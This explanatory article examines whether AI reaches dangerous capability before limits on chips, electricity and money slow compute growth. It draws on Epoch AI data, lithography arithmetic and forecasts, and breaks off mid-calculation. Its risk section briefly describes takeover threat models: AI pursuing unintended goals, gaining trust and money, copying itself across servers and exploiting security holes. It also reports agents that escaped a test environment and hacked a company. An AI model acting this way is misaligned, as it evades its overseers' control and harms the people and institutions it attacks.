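# Whether dangerous AI capability arrives before compute, energy, data and capital limits slow scaling

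## The argument from scaling and the objection that it is a bet on timing

Scaling, in artificial intelligence (AI), means making models more capable by using more computing power, more data and better methods for using both. It accounts for much of the improvement from the language models of 2019, which could barely stay on topic for a few paragraphs, to those of 2026, which have solved open problems in mathematics. Much of the worry that AI could cause a catastrophe starts from the expectation that scaling will continue. But the computing power used for the largest models has been growing several-fold a year, and many forecasters expect shortages of chips, electricity, data or money to slow that growth between about 2028 and 2032. The question is whether AI will become dangerous before that slowdown or more slowly afterwards, if at all.

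### What scaling is

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers (parameters) that turn an input into an output. Most training repeats one loop over trillions of pieces of data. The network predicts what comes next in a piece of text, a program compares the prediction with the real text, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the next prediction slightly better. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, which researchers count in FLOP (floating-point operations). With more compute, a developer can use more parameters, which capture subtler patterns, and train them on more data.

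Benjamin Todd, in 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an article that the careers charity published in March 2025 and revised in October 2026, puts the growth of training compute at more than fourfold a year since modern deep learning began. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, for Todd a system that does almost all cognitive tasks better than humans.) Developers got there by spending more and by buying more efficient chips. They also found better methods. Algorithmic progress, meaning improvement in methods that lets the same compute produce a more capable model, has made each operation go about three times further each year. Multiplying the two gives effective compute:

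effective compute = training compute × gain from algorithmic progress

On Todd's figures, that is 4 × 3, or twelvefold a year, slightly more than one order of magnitude (a factor of ten). The second figure, for algorithms, is much less certain than the first. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science with contributions from over 100 experts, gives fivefold a year for the most compute-intensive models but anything from twofold to sixfold for algorithms, so the product could be anywhere from tenfold to thirtyfold.

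Scaling no longer means only running the prediction loop for longer. Since 2024, developers have put a growing share of training compute into reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and is trained to favor the chains of reasoning that led to correct ones. Todd thinks this now uses most of the training compute. Models also do better when they can use more compute on each question and when the software around them provides tools and memory. These gains are hard to capture in a single figure for effective compute, which is one reason to treat that figure as a rough measure.

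The main evidence that more compute will bring more capability is a set of regularities that researchers call scaling laws. When developers increase training compute tenfold, performance tends to improve by a predictable amount, and according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues this has held across six orders of magnitude of model size. They add that the laws describe past data and may break down beyond it, and that they predict technical scores, not usefulness. OpenAI, for example, discontinued GPT-4.5 even though its technical gains were in line with the scaling laws.

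Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) report a more direct test in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They measure capability by time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. They studied two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family differ in training compute but share their algorithms. When time horizon was plotted against compute, both on logarithmic scales, the points lay close to straight lines over about four orders of magnitude. A single slope for all 30 data points explained about 91% of the variation within each combination of model family and benchmark, and 95% after a correction for models whose developers had not balanced size and data efficiently. However, they tested only two families, inferred some of the time horizons from scores on other tests, and saw some flattening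 at the top. They do not call the result decisive.

### The risk argument in four premises

The case for catastrophic risk from continued scaling comes down to this:

1. The capability of AI systems grows with the inputs to their training.
2. Those inputs will keep growing.
3. At some level of capability, AI systems can cause a catastrophe, by their own actions or in the hands of people who misuse them.
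4. The safeguards against this may fail, or may not be ready.

All four appear in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), a short consensus paper by 25 researchers that *Science* published in 2024. The researchers observe that technology companies had the cash to scale their latest training runs by a factor of 100 to 1,000, while chips were becoming 1.4 times more cost-effective and training algorithms 2.5 times more efficient each year. They see no fundamental reason for progress to stop at human level.

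The harm they describe comes from autonomous systems with goals that nobody intended. The reward signal used in training only partly captures what developers want, and training data never covers every situation, so a system may end up pursuing something else. If it is capable enough, it could win people's trust, acquire money, copy itself across servers and exploit security holes in the software that banks, militaries and governments run on. It might not need to do any of this if competition pushes companies and governments into handing over decisions and cutting back on human checks. The authors estimate that only 1–3% of AI publications concern safety, and they doubt that the open problems will resolve themselves as systems improve. Their paper devotes one sentence to the possibility that AI speeds up AI research, although some academic critics charge that estimates of extreme risk assume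 such recursive improvement.

The policy paper *Taking control* (2023) is blunter, and attributes extinction risk from AI directly to scaling. It also describes the most advanced systems of its day as not yet powerful enough to pose that risk. This implies that the risk begins at some level above the systems of 2023, and the paper's case for urgency depends on companies approaching that level.

A danger threshold is a stated level of capability at which a given kind of severe harm becomes feasible. There are several such thresholds, and they may be far apart. They include the ability to break into computer networks without human help, to give a novice the means to make a biological weapon, and to overpower human attempts at control. AGI is a different kind of marker because it describes breadth of ability, not a harm. Todd does not think AGI has arrived, but he points to the Hugging Face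 incident of 2026, in which teams of AI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked a real company. So at least one kind of harm has turned out to be possible well short of AGI.

### The objection

None of the four premises contains a date or a quantity, and the objection starts from that gap. Call the period in which AI compute can keep growing at about its recent rate the scaling window. If the window closes around 2030, the second premise is true only for a few more years, and the argument delivers a catastrophe on that schedule only if

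danger threshold ≤ capability reached by the end of the window

Someone who accepts all four premises could still reject this inequality. To conclude that the risk is urgent, one has to strengthen the second premise to say that inputs will keep growing at roughly the recent rate until capability has passed the threshold. The argument so far gives no reason to believe that capability will pass the threshold before input growth slows, so critics can call the case for risk a bet on timing.

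Bengio, Hinton and colleagues report that investment in training the leading models was tripling every year. If their factor of 100 to 1,000 refers to cost, then at that pace spending would grow a hundredfold in a little over four years, and even a thousandfold increase would take only a little over six. Counting from the paper's first appearance in October 2023, the cash would run out between about the start of 2028 and the start of 2030. Growing revenue and outside investors can push those dates back, and companies have since drawn on both.

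The objection shows that the argument needs another premise, but it does not show that the premise is false, and it does not apply to any threshold that AI has already passed. The 25 authors also allowed for a longer timeline than the objection implies. They asked readers to take seriously the possibility of highly powerful general systems "within the current decade or the next", which extends well past 2030.

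### Where the idea of a window comes from

The best-known statements of the window come from people arguing that AGI is near, rather than from sceptics. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team and then founded an investment firm focused on AGI, set it out in June 2024 in a 165-page essay, *Situational Awareness*. Axios, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), called the essay a useful synthesis of Silicon Valley conversations that relied on "lots of speculation and projection".

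In "It's this decade or bust", an addendum to the first chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, Aschenbrenner explains why he now thinks it is reasonable to concentrate so much of the probability of AGI on one decade. He used to think the probability should be spread evenly over many decades, because nobody knows what AGI takes. He now sees the uncertainty as being over how many orders of magnitude of effective compute AGI requires, and the world does not cross those at an even rate. He estimates about five in the four years after GPT-4 and more than ten over the decade, compared with 1 to 1.5 per decade from Moore's law, the historical doubling of transistors on a chip.

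Suppose, for example, that the requirement for AGI is equally likely to fall anywhere in the next ten orders of magnitude, and that developers cross one order of magnitude a year for five years and a quarter of one a year after that. Half of the probability then falls in the first five years, and the other half is spread over the next twenty. Even someone with no opinion about what AGI requires, beyond that range, would therefore assign a disproportionate share of the probability to the early years.

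Aschenbrenner argues that this period of rapid progress has to end because it depends on gains that can happen only once. Spending on a single model is rising from about a million dollars towards computing clusters costing $100 billion or even $1 trillion by the end of the decade. After that, it can grow only about as fast as the economy, around 2% a year. Chip designers gain a lot from specialising hardware for AI and using less precise number formats, but a fully specialised chip cannot be specialised further. Algorithms improve quickly while money and talent pour into the field, but that influx slows once most of the suitable people already work there. He expects algorithmic progress to slow rather than reach a hard limit, and he regards this as the least certain part of the forecast. He concludes that if the present run-up does not produce AGI within five to ten years, it might be a long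 way out.

Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes about the future of AI, made a similar case in an interview. He argued that AI is more likely to arrive in any given year while the field is moving unusually fast through the range of possible input levels. *Views on when AGI comes*, an Alignment Forum post, quotes the interview and disputes his argument.

Todd argues, simplifying a bit by his own admission, that either AI reaches AGI by around 2030 or progress slows significantly. He expects the drivers of progress to hold until at least 2028 and the bottlenecks to arrive between 2028 and 2032. He adds a limit on people to the limits on compute. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in March 2025, and no field can keep multiplying its researchers at that rate. But he allows that by then AI systems might earn enough to fund their own expansion, or do enough of the research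 themselves, to maintain or increase the pace. He gives a probability of very roughly 40% to the fast scenario, in which AI has transformative effects within the next few years.

Aschenbrenner and Todd offer the window as a reason to take seriously the possibility that AGI will arrive soon. The objection follows from the same reasoning. If most of the chance of AGI falls before about 2030, each year that passes without it is evidence that it requires more scaling, and that further scaling will be slower. It is hard to accept the argument and reject the objection. Both concern AGI, however, and a danger threshold well below AGI could be reached within the window even if AGI is not.

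### A halt, a slowdown and a ceiling

Writers on both sides switch between three different claims about what happens when rapid scaling ends, which have very different implications for risk.

A halt, or stall, means that capability stops improving. Bengio, Clare and colleagues treat four OECD scenarios for 2030 as plausible: progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The historical comparison for a stall is the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at around 500 knots. If progress halts below a given capability threshold, AI will not reach that threshold until progress resumes.

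In a slowdown, capability keeps rising but less quickly, as the discovery of antibiotics did after the 1960s, so it reaches the same threshold later. Proponents of the window predict this themselves. Aschenbrenner foresees a "slow slog", and Todd writes that progress "won't suddenly halt". Whitfill and colleagues also derive a slowdown in their model, in which time horizon rises as a power of effective compute and algorithmic progress depends on the compute available for experiments. In that model, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon, so a level of capability that was two years away is then four years away. The model leaves out any speed-up from AI doing the research itself. A slowdown makes the risk argument less urgent but does not refute its premises. It may also help with the fourth premise, since safety researchers would get more time, provided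 that they use it.

A ceiling is a limit on what scaling can achieve however long it continues. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in November 2025 that today's models "generalize dramatically worse than people", and the episode's title describes the field as moving from an age of scaling to an age of research. If he is right and more compute does not fix the problem, then progress requires a new idea. *Views on when AGI comes* similarly says that the field does not seem to have the understanding AGI requires, while professing almost no idea how much more is needed. A ceiling of this kind would undermine the first premise regardless of when chips run short. But it would prevent dangerous capability only if it lay below the danger threshold, and a system could generalise much worse than a person and still be very good at breaking into networks.

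The forum post *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* mixes a claim about a ceiling on what scaling can achieve with a claim about supply. It first denies that AI can make up for learning inefficiently by using vastly more data and compute. It then argues that the extra compute is physically impossible, citing a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord that scaling up reinforcement learning by as much again would take five times the electricity the world now generates in a year. Either claim could be true without the other, and better chips or methods that need less compute could relieve an electricity shortage without fixing a flaw in how models learn. The OECD's stall scenario also mixes the two, since its possible causes include both diminishing returns from larger training runs and a lack of computing resources.

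Of the three, only the slowdown follows from compute limits alone, and timing matters most in that case. Judging the bet requires measuring how fast compute is growing, estimating when limits on chips, electricity, money and data will take effect, and converting slower growth in compute into slower growth in capability. It then requires choosing a danger threshold and estimating where it lies and how likely AI is to cross it before scaling slows. The last step is to ask how much of the case for risk would remain if AI does not cross the threshold by then.

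## Measuring how fast AI compute is growing

Published figures for the growth of AI compute range from about 2.5 times a year to about 5. Over five years, the higher rate leads to 32 times as much compute as the lower one, so forecasts depend heavily on which rate is used. Most of the figures come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks chips, data centres and training runs. They differ mainly because they are based on different measures and periods. The table gives Epoch AI's latest figure for each series.

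| Series | Growth per year | Period | Question it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute used to train one frontier model | about 5× | since 2020 | How capable the next models may be |
| The world's stock of AI chips | about 3.3× | since 2022 | How much compute exists in total |
| New AI chips sold | about 2.5× | since 2024 | How fast suppliers are expanding |
| World capacity to run AI agents | 4.6× | one year, published November 2026 | How many agents can work at once |
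| OpenAI's data-centre power | about 3× | 2024 and 2025 | How much electricity a laboratory needs |
| Compute spending | 4× at Anthropic, 3× at OpenAI | recent years | How much money a laboratory needs |

### Compute per training run

The compute used to train a single model is the measure of compute most closely linked to that model's capability, and Todd's figure of more than fourfold growth a year refers to this measure. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* recommended summarising the trend as growth of four to five times a year. For frontier language models (the most advanced at any given time), Epoch AI now estimates roughly fivefold growth a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six times.

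This series also has the worst recent data. The largest training run for which Epoch AI has an estimate is that of xAI's Grok 4, a model from July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. There are no public estimates for the closed models of 2026, so the claim that training compute is still growing fivefold a year is an extrapolation from an older trend. The size of the largest data centres offers a rough check. Epoch AI finds that the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is growth of about 3.3 times a year. For training compute to grow fivefold a year, developers would also have to train for longer, combine several sites or use more of each site for one model.

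Developers have been training for longer. Epoch AI broke down the growth in training compute since 2018 and found that each year developers used about 1.69 times as many chips, the chips were 1.41 times as fast and the runs lasted 1.53 times as long. These multiply to about 3.6, a bit less than the 4.2 that Epoch AI measured directly, because many models lack data on one or more of the parts. For models with complete data, the product grew 4.3 times a year. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth on a logarithmic scale. The hardware behind frontier training runs grew only about 2.4 times a year. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* notes that this was close to the growth of the world's stock of Nvidia chips, then 2.3 times a year.

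### Chips sold and chips in use

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* adds up different kinds of chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, units of computing capacity equal to one Nvidia H100 chip. It divides each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations, a form of low-precision arithmetic now common in AI, by the H100's rate. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, for example, count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The measure relies on stated specifications, and real performance can differ. It also counts chips on delivery and doesn't subtract those that owners retire.

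Chip retirements probably have little effect on the amount of compute in operation while the stock grows this fast, but the delay between delivery and use has a large effect. Chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million of these were operating if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two.

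The growth rates of 3.3 and 2.5 differ mostly because they cover different periods, though they seem to show total capacity growing faster than new sales. Epoch AI presents the 3.3 as growth in total available capacity since 2022, and *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of the finding, gives a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. But Epoch AI fitted that trend to quarterly sales too, according to the method Emberson quotes in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*. The trend includes 2023, when ChatGPT's success set off a rush for chips and, Epoch AI estimates, quarterly additions were growing about sixfold a year. The 2.5 estimate, from October 2026, covers only the period since 2024.

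The stock of AI compute can grow faster than sales for a while after such a surge, but the two growth rates converge. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025. If it rose from 6.7 million to 20 million H100-equivalents, buyers added 13.3 million that year. If annual sales now grow by a factor of 2.5 each year, the stock will reach about 53 million at the end of 2026 and 137 million a year later, growing by a factor of 2.7 and then 2.6. Unless sales speed up again, 2.5 is the better estimate of future annual growth in both the stock and sales.

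Sales may be slowing further. Epoch AI sees some sign of this since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant. Any slowdown could also reflect a lull between generations of chips, because Nvidia had not booked any sales of its new Rubin chips by July 2026. Quarterly figures also fluctuate. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, doubled its shipments between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents, more computing power than OpenAI had in total at the end of 2025.

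Counting operations also misses part of what makes newer chips useful. An AI agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps, writes one fragment of text at a time. For each fragment, the chips must fetch the model's parameters and a record of the earlier text from memory, so the speed of memory and of the links between chips can matter more than the speed of arithmetic. Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, published in November 2026, takes these speeds into account. (Inference means running a model after training.) Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that by this measure, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while raw 8-bit capacity grew 2.6 times. The higher figure is the relevant one for a danger that depends on how many agents can work at once, such as a large automated attack on computer networks. It is a much weaker guide to how large the next training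 run can be.

### What the leading laboratories have

OpenAI is the only frontier laboratory to have disclosed the electrical capacity of its data centres over several years. It had about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts these figures into about 103,000, 386,000 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 1.25 million to 2.2 million for the last figure. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, the conversion assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling, with some allowance for delay.

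OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold in two years, but its power grew only nine- to tenfold because newer chips do more work per watt. A forecast of electricity demand based on compute will be too high unless it corrects for this gain in efficiency.

These totals cover everything a laboratory does. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its compute in 2025 about evenly between serving users and research and development. In 2024, most of the research and development compute went to experiments rather than to the final training of models. A laboratory could therefore double its largest training run without any new chips, or double its chips without enlarging that run.

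Spending figures are more recent. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, according to Epoch AI. That is a rate of nearly $40 billion a year, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI estimates that spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, which Epoch AI describes as triple the 2025 figure.

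Over the long run, a dollar buys more computing each year, so compute should grow faster than spending. But it may not in a year of shortage. By May 2026, the hourly price of renting a chip had risen about 30% since the start of the year, and Anthropic had agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for capacity in xAI's data centres, possibly at a large premium.

### What the growth consists of

For the world as a whole, growth in computing capacity is roughly the growth in spending multiplied by the growth in price-performance, the computing power bought per dollar. Epoch AI puts the growth of capital spending by the largest cloud companies at about 70% a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* finds that price-performance has improved by 49% a year since 2023. Multiplying the two gives

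1.7 × 1.49 ≈ 2.5

which matches the measured growth in new capacity. The match is a little lucky. Capital spending also pays for buildings and electrical equipment, and price-performance hardly moved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. With the longer-run improvement of about 30% a year, the product would be 2.2.

A single laboratory can increase its compute faster than this by taking a larger share of the world's chips. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of rapid AI progress, projects that the world's stock of AI compute will grow 2.25 times a year through 2027, with chips becoming 1.35 times more efficient and production growing 1.65 times each year. It projects that the leading company's share will grow 1.5 times a year, so that company's compute will grow about 3.4 times a year. So far, the projected total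 looks slightly low. It was 18 million H100-equivalents for the end of 2025, while Epoch AI estimates that companies had sold 20 million.

Putting the parts together, with each term standing for a yearly growth factor:

training compute = world spending × price-performance × laboratory's share of world compute × run's share of the laboratory's compute × length of the run

The last three terms are one-time gains. Neither share can exceed 100%. Runs can get longer, but if their length grew 1.53 times a year, they would go from three months to more than two years in five years, and better chips and methods would probably overtake the model before it was finished. Price-performance can keep improving as long as chip designers keep finding gains. Spending can also keep growing, but it can't grow much faster than the economy forever.

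The historical growth rate of four to five times a year is a poor guide to what chip production alone can sustain. Developers initially used a small share of the world's hardware for short periods, and part of that growth came from using a larger share for longer.

### How soon the laboratories run out of room

Leading AI developers' share of the world's AI compute could still grow. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. With xAI and the AI laboratories at Google and Meta included, the share was probably still less than half. Epoch AI's later median estimates for the five add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or about 38% of the world total if 16 million were operating. Much of the remaining compute runs other companies' models, recommends posts and advertisements on social media or serves cloud customers.

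How much more of the world's AI compute the laboratories could take over depends on how much they already use, and ownership figures can make the remainder look smaller than it is. Five large technology companies owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. But OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute, and Google, which owns about a quarter of the world's total, lets its own laboratory use perhaps half of that or less.

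Epoch AI works through a deliberately simple example. Two laboratories start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their compute every year, while the world's triples. After *t* years their share is

20% × (4/3)ᵗ

The laboratories' share of compute doubles to 40% in about two and a half years, reaches 80% within five, and would reach 100% after 5.6 years. Before then, at a share of about 80%, the compute left for everyone else starts to shrink, so each further gain would mean taking chips away from customers who already have them.

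The timing is sensitive to small changes in either rate. If the world's compute grows 2.5 times a year, as recent sales suggest, the two laboratories reach 40% in a year and a half and 80% in three years. Counting from the end of 2025, that moves the squeeze from late 2030 to about the end of 2028. The laboratories may also slow down a little on their own. OpenAI internally forecast "low double-digit" gigawatts for 2027. At 12 gigawatts, its power would grow 2.5 times a year and its compute perhaps 3.3 times. If Anthropic grew at the same pace, the squeeze would again be about five years away. The two companies could also stop short of 80%, since Google, Meta and others want the same chips.

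Once the laboratories' share of the world's AI compute stops rising, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's. Their growth would fall from 4 times a year to 2.5, or from 0.6 orders of magnitude a year to 0.4, a slowdown of a third. This would happen even if every chip factory and power plant opened on schedule, which makes it a separate reason to expect the scaling window to close around 2028 to 2030. For the laboratories to keep quadrupling their compute each year, world spending on AI compute would have to grow about 2.7 times a year instead of 1.7. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

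However, it does not predict that progress will stop abruptly. If sales had been growing 2.5 times a year for some time and spending then stopped growing, price-performance would still improve by 49% a year. Ignoring retirements, the stock of chips would grow about 1.9 times in the first year and 1.7 times in the second.

### Mistaking a laboratory's growth for the world's

If all AI compute grew fourfold a year, as OpenAI's has, the world would have about 1,000 times as much after five years. At 2.5 times a year, the increase is just under 100-fold, so a forecast based on OpenAI's growth would be about ten times too high. It would also miss the slowdown that comes when the laboratories can no longer increase their share of the world's compute, because a world supply that quadrupled every year would let them keep quadrupling theirs. This error makes the period of rapid scaling in which dangerous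 capability could arrive look longer than it is, and adds orders of magnitude of training compute that nobody will have the chips to supply.

Using the growth rate of the world's supply to forecast the leading laboratories' compute gives bad answers about the near term. At 2.5 times a year, OpenAI's compute would have grown about sixfold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, but it grew about 17-fold. Forecasts of what the leading laboratories can train should therefore start from their own growth for the next two or three years, then switch at some point to the growth of the world's supply for the years around 2030.

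## Dating the limits on chips and electricity

Around 2030, AI compute will be able to grow only as fast as factories can make chips and data centres can get electricity to run them. According to the most detailed public estimate in 2024, electricity would run short first. By 2026, the main worry was a shortage of chips, and in particular of the machines that print them, which only one company makes.

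### The 2024 estimate

In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI examined whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year for the rest of the decade. The largest training runs at the time used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so six more years at that pace would give

5 × 10²⁵ × 4⁶ ≈ 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP

A model trained with that much compute would exceed GPT-4 by about as much as GPT-4 exceeded GPT-2.

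For each possible limit, Epoch AI used industry forecasts of supply in 2030 to estimate how much one developer could put into a single training run. It then converted that amount into FLOP, allowing for better chips and, in most cases, assuming runs of two to nine months.

| Physical limit | What one training run could use in 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity at one site | 1–5 gigawatts (GW) | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
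| Electricity across many US sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data links between sites | 4–20 petabits per second | 3 × 10²⁹ to 2 × 10³¹ |
| Delays inside the computation | – | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

The last row is what Epoch AI calls the latency wall. Training processes data in batches, one after another, and a larger model takes longer to process each batch. Beyond some size, which is still a long way off, a training run can't finish in a reasonable time however many chips it uses.

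Epoch AI concluded that training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be possible by 2030, with electricity most likely to be the first limit reached and chips the second. It also considered training data, which is the most uncertain limit. On this estimate, scaling can continue until at least 2030 if somebody funds it. But the estimate is loose, since the range for electricity across many sites spans a factor of 100, equivalent to more than three years of growth at fourfold a year.

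Electricity was the first limit because the margin was small. Epoch AI estimated that US data centres had about 40 GW of capacity in 2024 and would have about 90 GW by 2030 if capacity grew 15% a year. Other uses would take 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. The company with the largest share might have a third of that, or 10 GW, and might use 8 GW of it for a single training run.

Epoch AI estimated how much power a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need by scaling up from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100 chips drawing 27 megawatts (MW). The run would be about 5,000 times larger, but Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient by 2030, less precise arithmetic to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together these reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 200 times Llama's, or 6 GW. The central estimate of supply was only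 a third higher than that.

### Electricity since 2024

Two later forecasts put the power needed by the largest run of 2030 in the same region or higher. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper that the electricity industry's research institute wrote with Epoch AI, breaks the growth down as

growth in power = growth in training compute ÷ (growth in energy efficiency × growth in run length)

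The projection assumes that training compute keeps growing about 4.2 times a year, that efficiency improves 33–52% a year, and that runs get 10–20% longer each year. Runs had been lengthening faster than that, but many already last more than 100 days, which leaves less room to extend them. Power per run therefore grows between 2.2 and 2.9 times a year. Starting from about 100 MW in early 2025, the largest run would draw 1–2 GW in 2028 and 4–16 GW in 2030. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 study that Google DeepMind commissioned, gives a figure of about 10 GW.

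These are forecasts of demand, not limits. EPRI warns that it did not explicitly model constraints on supply and that runs of 10 GW may not be feasible by 2030, even if developers spread them over several sites. In its summary of the paper, Epoch AI considers the lower end of the forecasts consistent with announced data centres and is least sure about the upper end.

Supply has grown much faster than Epoch AI assumed in 2024. The compute forecast behind Europe 2031, a scenario of how AI might affect Europe, puts the world's AI data centres at about 30 GW at the start of 2026. If half of that was in the United States, which is EPRI's assumption and probably too low, the US had 15 GW. It would reach the 30 GW that Epoch AI assumed for 2030 in less than a year if it grew at the scenario's estimate of the current rate for AI capacity, a factor of about 2.2 a year.

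Individual companies are expanding at a similar speed. Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in March 2026 that OpenAI would go from about 2 GW to more than 6 GW in 2026 and to 12 GW in 2027. If he is right, OpenAI will soon have as much power in total as Epoch AI thought a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need. The power will be spread across many sites and mostly used for other things, so this doesn't mean that such a run is imminent. But it does make a shortage of electricity unlikely to prevent one by 2030.

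Electricity could still limit the total. Europe 2031 projects about 370 GW of AI capacity worldwide by 2031, a little under 70% of it in the US. The US share would be about 250 GW, or a fifth of current US generating capacity, and would require about 46 GW of new supply for AI every year. The US added a net 25 GW of gas plants a year between 2000 and 2010, a period of rapid construction. RAND, a research organisation whose forecast 80,000 Hours cites, projects about 160 GW of new US capacity of every kind from 2024 to 2028, or 40 GW a year.

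Todd reaches a similar conclusion from chip sales. Even if sales stayed at their current level, AI chips would use 4% or more of US electricity by 2028. Another tenfold increase by 2030 would require 40% or more of US electricity, which he considers possible, but only with a great many new power plants.

Power plants may be easier to build than to connect to the grid. Epoch AI found in 2024 that gas and solar plants could be built in under two years, but that new transmission lines took about ten. It also found that new plants waited five years on average for a connection to the US grid, and that transformers could take two years to arrive. Developers can avoid some of these delays by generating electricity next to the data centre, and xAI ran gas generators at its Memphis site while it waited for more grid power. According to Patel, Google has bought an energy company, put down deposits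 on turbines and started buying land that already has power.

Bypassing the grid can also cause disputes. When Amazon arranged to take up to 960 MW directly from a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, two utilities challenged the deal, arguing that it avoided a share of the grid's costs. Such disputes delay particular sites, but they have less effect on worldwide data center capacity as long as developers can build elsewhere. That effect will grow once the easy sites are gone.

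### Why chips became the tighter limit

So far, chip supply has also grown faster than estimated in 2024. Epoch AI calculated that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would take almost 20 million H100-equivalents. If one laboratory could get a fifth of the world's supply, that supply would have to be about 100 million. Total chip sales will pass that figure during 2027 if they keep growing at their recent rate.

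The more ambitious target in *AI in 2030* is harder to meet. Epoch AI judged there that the largest models of 2030 could use 1,000 times the compute of the largest in 2025, which from Grok 4 would mean about 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP. It noted that a frontier run used only about 2.5% of the world's installed AI chips, so training runs had room to grow faster than the stock, which it expected to grow 2.3 times a year. But the room is smaller than it looks. After five years of fourfold growth against 2.3-fold growth, one run would occupy

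2.5% × (4/2.3)⁵ ≈ 40%

of all the AI chips in the world. If runs also doubled in length, the share would be about 20%. That is conceivable for a company that puts nearly everything it has into one model, but it leaves no room for a further increase of the same kind after 2030.

Whether chip production can speed up depends on a long chain of suppliers. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes the processors for all the leading AI chips on silicon discs called wafers. Other companies make the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside each processor, and a step called advanced packaging joins the two. In 2024, Epoch AI saw packaging and memory as the bottlenecks. Wafers seemed plentiful because AI chips needed only about 5% of those from one of TSMC's advanced processes.

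Chip manufacturing capacity is now short. According to Patel, Google asked TSMC for more capacity in late 2025 and learned that it could get perhaps 5–10% more for 2026. Memory is also short. Patel expected suppliers to double or triple their prices again, and Nvidia was negotiating three-year deals with them to secure its share. Nvidia is now the largest customer of both TSMC and SK Hynix, the leading maker of high-bandwidth memory.

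Part of the reason is that AI chip production grew for years by taking over factories that used to serve phones and personal computers. Patel thinks this source of growth has run out, and that the limits on packaging, data centres and electricity were easier to relieve because their lead times are shorter. Amazon has built a data centre in eight months, while a chip factory takes two to three years to build and then needs equipment that is slow to make.

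### The lithography calculation

The scarcest piece of that equipment is the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, which uses light to print the finest patterns on a wafer. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes it. A leading-edge wafer passes through EUV machines about 20 times.

Patel calculates that it takes about three and a half machines, working for a year, to make the chips for a one-gigawatt data centre using Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation. The processors require about 55,000 wafers, and each wafer goes through a machine 20 times, for a total of 1.1 million passes. Memory and other parts bring the total to about 2 million. A machine can handle 75 wafers an hour and runs about 90% of the time, so it completes roughly 590,000 passes a year. The three and a half machines cost about $1.2 billion, and the finished data centre costs about $50 billion.

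ASML makes about 70 EUV machines a year, and Patel expects it to make 80 in 2027 and only slightly more than 100 a year by 2030. Chipmakers already have between 250 and 300. With the new deliveries, they would have about 700 at the end of the decade, enough to make 200 GW of AI chips a year if all of them were used for AI.

A ceiling of 200 GW a year is high. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wants to add a gigawatt a week by 2030, and Patel considers that compatible with the ceiling. But the ceiling limits the rate of growth, which is the subject of Todd's calculation.

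AI chips, he estimates, already take about half of the most advanced production capacity. Once their share has doubled there is nothing left to take over, and AI chip production can grow only as fast as chip production as a whole. Even with ASML at full stretch, new machines might allow that to grow by only 20% a year from 2029. If chips also improve by 30% a year, the yearly growth factor is

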